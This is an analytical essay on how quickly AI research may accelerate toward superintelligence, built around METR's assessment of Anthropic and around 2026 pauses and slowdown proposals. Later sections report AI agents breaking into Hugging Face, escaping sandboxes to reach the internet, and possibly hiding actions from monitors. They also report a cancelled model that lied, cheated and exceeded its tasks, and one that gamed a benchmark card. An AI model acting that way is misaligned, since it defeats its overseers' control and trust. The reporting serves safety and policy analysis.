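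Practice could also go much faster once it started. If an AI learned on the job and pooled what its copies learned, 10,000 copies working for a week would accumulate about 190 years of experience. They would very quickly learn the parts of a profession that give prompt feedback, but they would still have to wait for a two-year clinical trial to finish.

Until recently, it was unclear whether AI could learn on the job at all. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, July 2026) tested leading models on *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure game of cards and exploration. The models played up to 30 times while keeping notes, but did not improve. Claude Opus 4.8, which did all the engineering in the research projects set by Kirgis and colleagues, met far fewer of the game's 21 objectives than an expert, who met 20. It kept choosing the same kinds of deck when it should have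 been experimenting. Epoch AI concluded that models were still fairly limited by what their training covered.

That conclusion was out of date by September. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the best models were by then doing better on average than the median person who had learned the game under similar conditions, and occasionally as well as the best person. Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra at first got perfect scores in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, which the testers then banned. They had also changed the scoring from an average of the final games to the better of the last two, so the new scores aren't directly comparable with the July ones.

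Epoch AI's measurements of learning are more informative than the scores. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 met five more objectives with ten games to play instead of two, and other leading models gained two or three. In July the gains had been zero or negative. Reed doubted that researchers could develop good learning on the job without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Results from one game can't refute him, but models have begun to learn on the job, so fewer skills need custom-built training.

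### How many exceptions the definition allows

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland defined superintelligence as vastly exceeding the best human at *every* cognitive task. Taken literally, this means superintelligence arrives only when AI reaches that level in the last remaining field. An AI that transformed science, law and medicine would not qualify if it could not outdo the best human judge of perfume. The AI Futures Project's later standard, 95 per cent of remote jobs, excludes most hands-on laboratory work and allows some exceptions.

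The length of the gap can depend on the share of remote jobs that AI is slow to master. Suppose that after mastering AI research, an AI masters 80 per cent of remote jobs within three months and another 15 per cent within a year, but needs ten years for the rest. The gap for this step is then one year under the 95 per cent standard and ten years under the literal standard. If the slow group makes up 6 per cent of jobs instead of 5, the gap is ten years under both.

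The later standard allows an AI three months to prepare for each job, so one that knew nothing about insurance could qualify if it could learn insurance in that time. This helps the field-by-field route where feedback is quick, but does little for jobs in which it takes a year to find out whether a decision was good.

If AI still trails humans in a few per cent of skills, that may matter little in practice when those skills are isolated, but it matters much more when other work depends on them. For example, an AI might outperform human scientists at nearly every task in drug development but be unable to judge which early laboratory results to trust. The whole process would then have to wait for humans to make that judgement.

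## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

AI companies already use AI for much of their own research work, so forecasters can check some of these arguments against what has happened. To do so, they have to distinguish the share of the work that AI does, the amount each worker produces, and the pace at which the company's AI improves. Only the pace bears directly on the length of takeoff, and it can barely change even when the other two rise sharply. Suppose the share of a company's code written by AI goes from 10% to 90%. If the engineers spend most of the time they save on checking that code, each may finish only 50% more work. If their projects then have to wait for chips, the next model may arrive only a few weeks early.

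### What AI does and what workers produce

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company also estimated, in an index published in September, that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings for the index.

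Two points don't fix a curve. A straight line through them passes 50 per cent in February 2027 and reaches 100 per cent a year later, while an S-shaped curve through the same points passes 90 per cent in February 2027. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation falls between the two. He expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and perhaps to do nearly all of it by the end of that year, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.)

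Even if the share of work that Claude leads were measured reliably, it would not be enough to work out how much faster research has become. By Amdahl's law, if AI takes over work that used to fill 26 per cent of researchers' time, that alone makes research at most 1.35 times as fast. AI may also help people with the other 74 per cent, but the share doesn't include that help.

Studies of programmers suggest that AI can increase coding activity much more than it increases the output of finished software. Pull requests, the batches of changes that programmers submit for approval, were at 2.09 times their baseline in a study by He and colleagues. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. These figures don't carry over directly to AI research, because an AI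 company wants one better model rather than many more programs. But extra code can also fail to produce extra discoveries.

The gains that Anthropic reports for its own staff are much larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 at eight times their earlier level, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In informal polls on Slack, staff using the most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

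Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into their answers, and a company speeds up less than its individual workers do. METR's randomised trial of 2025 is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. In it, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer over their tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. The trial is too old to show whether today's tools help, and METR had gathered newer data on developers by the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

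In May, METR (2026) raised similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which matters a good deal for takeoff.

### The pace of progress before November

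Forecasters usually measure the pace of AI progress by how many points the best models gain each year on a combined score such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. This assumes that a point represents about the same improvement at the top of the scale as at the bottom, which nobody can check directly.

By measures of capability, AI progress had already accelerated once before AI could do much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight and accelerating curves to four such measures and compared how well each curve predicted held-back results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length. These models first appeared in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to contribute much to research, so people must have produced most of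 the acceleration. Faster progress alone therefore doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own development.

Anthropic has a formal reason to separate the two. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things hold:

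- It observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI doing research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

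METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The estimate of 1.97 is so close to the threshold of 2 that a small change in method can change whether Anthropic has met it, although the difference has almost no effect on a forecast of takeoff.

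In September most statements still pointed to a modest effect. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI, though thezvi recalls that its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. Ramez Naam read OpenAI's models' results on real research tasks inside the company as flat. OpenAI wrote in a blog post that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. This doesn't rule out a large speed-up, because AI could make research much faster while people still direct it.

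Cunningham and colleagues calculated in the same month that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet self-sustaining. Lifland's estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find implies that each time software becomes ten times as efficient, a company's yearly research output has to roughly double, or the next tenfold gain will take longer than the last. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, doubling output on the same chips takes about four times the labour. So for the feedback to sustain itself, AI has to make researchers about four times as productive again with every tenfold gain. An AI that helps only with coding can't keep doing this, because its help stops growing once coding takes almost no time.

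### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff who had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The team had access to a wide range of internal data. According to thezvi, who quotes the assessment at length, this included:

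- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amount agents spent on them
- records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models and how that had changed
- training compute, headcount, and which staff had produced which advances
- spending on AI agents, and documents on research that AI had done by itself
- about 15 interviews with important staff, which excluded some sensitive subjects

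The headline figure rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Estimates differ in which models they count and how much they rely on judgement.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
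| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |

The middle two rows of the table below the index figure come from *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a report by Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site. It says METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

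METR got a higher figure than the Haiku 5.5 card because it counted models that the card did not. Anthropic finished training three of those models between July and October but had released none of the three, so outsiders can't test the most recent part of the curve. Thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that its rate did not otherwise change.

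METR acknowledged that the index is also biased, because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on these than on the rest of research. The pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow too, which would exaggerate any speedup measured against it.

Later in November, METR published its own tests of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that these abilities were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The tests don't depend on Anthropic's private data, but they measure what models can do, not how much those abilities speed up a company's work.

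### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more computing power every year, but it had also been doing so before October 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises the reasoning that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

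If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the rise, AI alone raised it to about 1.7. The AI Futures Project used this figure in its November forecast. The figure is uncertain because both inputs are. With the same 80 per cent share, the speed-up from AI would be only 1.24 if the pace were 1.3, and 2.6 if the pace were 3.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped researchers rather than contributing on its own, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He described METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). So if the doubling is real,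 it happened while people still made the decisions that require the most research taste.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It found no strong evidence of one in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it had little confidence in its final view.

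### How independent the evidence is

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed on some points. According to Brinsa, the doubling was the judgement of most of the people who worked on the assessment.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR could say only that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the detailed reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI and the analysis of bottlenecks. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers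 how to go faster.

Outsiders can see the index scores and refit the curve, so they can argue about whether the pace doubled. The redactions prevent them from checking the 80 per cent figure, which matters more for takeoff, so they must trust METR's judgement. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public for the first time. An impression of rapid progress could raise the share price, but admitting that AI was accelerating its own development could bring stricter regulation, so it is hard to say which way the company's interests would have biased the result. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The statement carries some weight because a company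 is legally liable for misleading investors in such a filing, but the wording commits Anthropic to very little. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

OpenAI has offered less evidence about its pace. In its system card of 17 November, it reportedly rated a model High for AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, High meant that the model helped about as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. That describes the help workers get, the second of the three quantities. The higher level, Critical, could apply if AI produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept doing so for several months. A model could therefore be rated High whether OpenAI's pace had doubled or risen much less.

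### Other explanations for Anthropic's faster pace

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of notes begun in 2024, that OpenAI had gone through something very similar. In mid-to-late 2024, the score of the best available models began to rise about twice as fast. OpenAI's models caused this, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until about a year later, when theirs was about the same size. So each company may have sped up once, for the same reason, with Anthropic benefiting from large-scale reasoning training later.

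This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. OpenAI's scores rose in roughly a straight line after the break, without coding agents good enough to explain the faster pace. Anthropic's acceleration has lasted a year, but that is therefore only weak evidence that AI caused it.

The two explanations predict different trends for OpenAI. If coding agents can double the pace of a company's progress, they should have sped up OpenAI as well, since its staff also use very strong agents. OpenAI's trend would have steepened a second time, to about four times its original slope. The public record shows no second increase, as nostalgebraist notes. OpenAI could have unreleased models that would change its trend, as Anthropic's did, and METR may have seen evidence against this explanation that it could not publish. Anthropic remains a single case until someone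 makes a similar assessment inside OpenAI.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that part of the rise might be a one-off jump. Mythos is a larger family of models than Opus, so its arrival could have lifted the scores all at once. A jump at that point, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data well. dprkay still expected some acceleration from using Mythos inside the company, and METR had argued against a jump with no change in the trend. But a company doesn't get the same jump again unless it builds a still larger model, so a forecaster who accepts this fit should extrapolate 1.63 rather than 1.9.

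The period is short and includes few models, so a few scores can change the result a great deal. By dprkay's reading, each of two pairs on the graph seems to be an early and a late version of the same model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year.

### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute, and AI has not yet changed how fast compute grows, so software progress must more than double for total progress to double. Researchers need experiments as well as ideas to improve software, so their labour must increase by an even larger factor.

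The first step depends on the share of progress that comes from software. If that share is half, and AI makes total progress *a* times as fast, software progress must become 1 + 2(*a* − 1) times as fast. In the second step, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, so the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in software. The table shows the results for METR's range, assuming that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration.

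| Overall pace | Pace with AI's contribution alone | Software progress | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 4.2 times | 18 times |

Cotra puts the present figure for labour higher, at perhaps 10, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Hiring and growing chip supplies used to make up for ideas getting harder to find, but they were enough only for the old pace, so AI's help has to keep increasing to sustain a faster one. Ten times the labour here means it is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. This differs from giving each researcher nine assistants, which would bring coordination problems.

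Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation could match many other figures, depending on the weight given to labour in research. With a weight of 0.7 instead of one half, a 2.4-fold software speed-up would need only about 3.6 times the labour, and with a weight of 0.3 it would need about 20 times.

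The calculation also bears on how tightly chips limit research. If labour and chips have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double the pace of software progress on the same chips. METR's central figure implies that software progress is already 2.4 times as fast. If AI caused the acceleration, and if software contributes half of progress, then the tightest version of the chip limit is wrong. METR's low figure implies a pace of only 1.5 times, which even that version allows.

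### How forecasters responded

Several forecasters moved their dates within days. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. The pace METR reported was five months ahead of his group's scenario, *AI 2027*, which many people had called too aggressive. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi.

Paul Christiano's response drew particular attention because he had long argued for a gradual takeoff. In 2018 he predicted that the world economy would double over four years before it doubled in one. After METR's report he gave three days of talks and a long podcast interview. According to thezvi's summary, he said that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon and that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause. AIs might gain control before they surpassed people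 at virtually everything, so his forecast doesn't specify the length of the gap between automated coding and superintelligence. It is, however, hard to reconcile with a slow decade after coding is automated.

thezvi also expected rapid progress but thought that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and objected to treating superintelligence in that year as the expected outcome rather than as a serious possibility. He also thought that people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the same trend all along.

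There was a reasonable case for waiting, because the companies had an interest in their own claims, whereas METR had seen the data and had no stake in the answer. But the forecasters who changed their forecasts most were relying on METR's view that AI had caused the acceleration. If the objection from OpenAI's experience in 2024 is right, they should partly reverse that change. A one-off doubling from reasoning training still brings every milestone closer, but it gives no reason to expect another doubling soon.

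### Why a doubling fits a short gap or a long one

Suppose METR is right, and that Anthropic is progressing at twice the old pace when AI finishes automating its coding. The gap's length still depends on how much progress remains before superintelligence and on what happens to the pace in the meantime. The table measures the remaining progress in the years it would have taken at the old pace.

| Remaining progress at the old pace | Pace stays at 2 times | Pace doubles every year | Pace doubles every six months |
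|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.5 years | 1 year | 10 months |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 30 years | 15 years | 3.5 years | 2.2 years |

All nine scenarios start with AI doubling the pace of research. That measurement rules out an AI that adds nothing to research, but it leaves a range from ten months to fifteen years. In a tenth possible scenario, AI's help stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find. The pace would then fall from double back towards its old level, and progress that would take ten years at the old pace could take nearly that long.

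Future gains also depend on how AI contributed to the doubling. If it mostly made coding faster, the company already has much of the benefit of automated coding, and the last step to full automation may add little. Research would then speed up again only when AI learned to choose experiments. If the doubling came from AI that increasingly contributes ideas, the gains could continue past the coding milestone. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI assistance, which could mean either faster coding or ideas.

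A faster pace can lengthen the gap. METR's figure applies to well-specified tasks, which include most coding, but a superhuman AI researcher also needs judgement that is hard to score. Suppose that at the old pace AI would have automated coding in two years and reached superintelligence in six, held back after that first milestone by a lack of research taste. If only the well-specified skills improve twice as fast, AI automates coding in one year but still takes six to reach superintelligence, so the gap grows from four years to five.

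## Whether developers or governments would stop between the milestones

All of these calculations assume that the company keeps going as fast as it can. The gap would be longer if a company with a superhuman coder decided to build nothing more capable for a while, or if a government forbade it to. Most takeoff models leave out such pauses. Lifland and colleagues do so on purpose, because they think forecasting the fastest feasible development is more informative than guessing how likely each kind of slowdown is.

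A pause lengthens the gap only if it comes after AI has taken over coding. An earlier pause delays both milestones and leaves the time between them about the same.

### Two endings and a plan

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote two endings for *AI 2027*, first a "race" ending and then a more hopeful "slowdown" ending that starts from roughly the same premises. They said they tried to predict accurately in both and recommended neither.

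The two endings of AI 2027 diverge between the milestones, after the leading company has its superhuman coder. In the race ending, the company keeps developing more capable AI, and its superintelligence eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, according to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the company learns that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended, and shuts it down. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025), the American government then pools the country's computing power, outside researchers join the work, and the company switches to designs whose reasoning people can read.

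In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the company still builds a superintelligence, and it is still more capable than China's. The pause is shorter than the American lead. The other companies are three to nine months behind, which gives the leader some time to pause. In the 2026 sequel, two strong competitors are only one month behind, so a leader that paused for longer would lose first place. Lifland and colleagues estimated in August that China's best models trailed American ones by about four months on Epoch AI's index, though they suspected the real gap was larger.

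AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, avoids this limit by having the rivals stop together. In this scenario, also called Plan A, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, though its authors think it plausible enough to aim for. In Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Thomas Larsen described spreading the same development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". If AI took over coding in 2028, for example, the gap between the milestones would be two years without their action and twelve with it.

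*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that under the deal, which bans runaway intelligence explosions, the economy still roughly doubles every year and only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. Companies could therefore earn a great deal from AI that falls short of superintelligence, which makes a long stop easier to imagine than if they had to give up those profits.

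In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) found the economic argument weak even if one accepts the technological one, and doubted the policy recommendations for that reason. But two governments could agree to a delay whether or not the economy grew as the scenario describes. A reader commenting on the authors' announcement raised a more serious problem, which is that the plan needs political leaders to believe by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence with China. If they don't believe it, they have no reason to make the deal. If they do, the commenter thought Washington might prefer to take over the AI companies.

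*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people know how to build it safely. It acknowledges that governments won't adopt such a treaty soon and proposes building up to it in stages.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

Two leading companies stopped some of their work in 2026 after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. In response, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. It stopped more work in August and September.

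| Work stopped | Length of the stop | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | OpenAI resumed it |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI started the run |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | OpenAI resumed it on 1 October |
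| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Cancelled | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Anthropic kept training new models |

The September stop began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and cut off internet access before it resumed training.

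OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, which had reviewed its systems earlier in the year, had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, three weeks after doing so. A rival that had stopped on the understanding that OpenAI was stopping too would have fallen behind during those weeks without knowing it.

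GPT-6.1 Astra is different because OpenAI gave up a product. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, but it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Customers got a successor two to seven weeks later than they would have got the cancelled model. Even so, the cancellation is weak evidence about takeoff, because withholding a model from customers doesn't slow research if the company can still use it internally.

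The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they add about 20 per cent to the computing power that parts of training need. If that applied to all training, and OpenAI's stock of chips grew as fast as the world's, about 3.3-fold a year, the company would reach any given amount of useful training about eight weeks later than it would without the safeguards. That delay is more than twice the combined length of the August and September training pauses.

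All of this happened before any company had fully automated its coding, so it probably didn't lengthen the gap between the two milestones. It suggests that companies might later stop for weeks after an alarming failure, at some cost, and then carry on. None of them stopped because a model had become too capable at AI research.

### Calls for a slower pace

Many people inside the companies wanted more than this. In July, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate halt. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic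 both endorsed the message.

In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Three days after that report Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, hoping to gain "an extra year or two" for safety measures to catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

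Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and Trump said in late September that the United States would not slow down. By late November some senators were calling for action (thezvi, *AI #196*), but the government had imposed no slowdown.

Anthropic did not slow down much either. It completed one training run in August or September and another in September or October, around the time of its own partial pause and Amodei's essay. METR judged that the company was then improving its models about twice as fast as before. This could be hypocrisy, or Anthropic may have been willing to slow down only if its rivals did too. Either explanation implies that it would not slow down unilaterally.

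Anthropic's formal rules do not clearly commit it to stopping either. By the time it reaches its threshold for dramatic acceleration, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its AI development, according to Rodriguez. Those measures are conditions for continuing the research, which they would make safer and may slow a little.

### Why longer pauses are harder

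The more AI takes over research, the more progress a company gives up by stopping alone. If AI has made research 25 times as fast, the speed Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, an 11-day pause gives up as much progress as humans alone would make in about nine months. A rival with similar AI could use those 11 days to pass the company that stopped. The reasons for caution would also be stronger then, but competitors would need to see the danger at the same time and trust each other to act on it.

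Commercial pressure also discourages developers from stopping. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

A government could make every company in its country stop, but it would still worry about other countries. Lifland and colleagues warned in November that if an American company soon trained a superhuman AI researcher, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the model itself. They concluded that companies should pause before building one, ideally together and then under an international agreement. Others could cite the same threat as a reason to hurry.

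Sceptics of such an agreement say that nobody could detect cheating without futuristic technology. Choussat and Khoja answer that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Rivals would then learn promptly of OpenAI's unannounced restart. Such access would be less helpful for detecting a secret project outside those companies.

Auditors would also need something to measure. In November OpenAI published data on how its models' perplexity had fallen over time, urged others to do the same, and proposed using the figure to set the pace. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so it tracks the first stage of training. An AI's skill at research also depends on later stages, including the reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused in August. A company could speed up those stages while its perplexity fell on schedule.

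Christiano argues that companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it matters most. A slowdown before AI takes over coding would not directly lengthen the gap between the milestones, but it could do so indirectly if companies and governments used the time to agree on rules and test ways to verify compliance.

### How much a pause changes the gap

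Suppose AI development is running at twice its old pace when AI finishes taking over coding, and the pace then doubles every year. The table shows how long the gap would be with and without three kinds of restraint. In the capped case, an agreement holds progress at twice the old pace without pausing it.

| Remaining progress at the old pace | No restraint | Two-month pause | 18-month pause | Pace capped |
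|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 1.2 years | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 years | 2.2 years | 2.3 years | 3.7 years | 5 years |
| 30 years | 3.5 years | 3.7 years | 5 years | 15 years |

A two-month pause hardly affects the uncertainty, because it adds the same two months to every gap in the table and the longest is still two and a half years longer than the shortest. But if the gap is only a year, two months give people a sixth more time to test a model, fix its security or decide whether to go on. An eighteen-month pause, in the middle of the range Amodei hoped for, would more than double that time.

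The pauses might achieve less than the table suggests, because companies would probably keep buying chips. After 18 months of growth at 3.3-fold a year, a company would restart with six times as many chips, which would ease any shortage for experiments and let it recover some of the lost time. A cap avoids a sudden restart. It also removes the acceleration, so the length of the gap depends entirely on how much progress remains, which nobody knows well.

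### One forecast for the technology and one for the world

Forecasters would be clearer if they reported both the gap they expect if development proceeds unhindered and the gap they expect after allowing for human choices. Suppose a forecaster thinks the unhindered gap is one year. She gives a 60 per cent chance that nobody intervenes, a 25 per cent chance of a pause that adds a year, and a 15 per cent chance of an agreement that adds ten. Her average is two years and nine months. A colleague who expects slower research and no intervention might give the same average, but he thinks governments have time to wait and see, while she thinks superintelligence will follow within a year unless somebody acts.

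Developers and governments deciding whether to slow down need the estimate that assumes no slowdown. An estimate that already includes one could lead a government to think it has plenty of time, making a slowdown less likely. People planning for what will happen, such as ministry officials preparing for job losses, need the estimate that includes any expected slowdown.

Reporting both numbers also makes it easier to learn why a forecast was wrong. If coding is automated in 2027 and superintelligence has not arrived by 2030, a forecaster who gave only one number could blame either slow research or an unexpected pause. With both numbers and a record of what work companies stopped and for how long, others could check which explanation was right.

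The second figure will be rougher, because it depends on politics as well as technology. Lifland and colleagues' August model simulates the leading company's training run, so they can now predict how much each milestone would slip if a policy cut the computing power available for AI development. To estimate the second figure, they would also have to judge how likely any government is to adopt such a policy. Events in 2026 support a high probability of pauses lasting weeks, but give much less reason to expect one lasting years.
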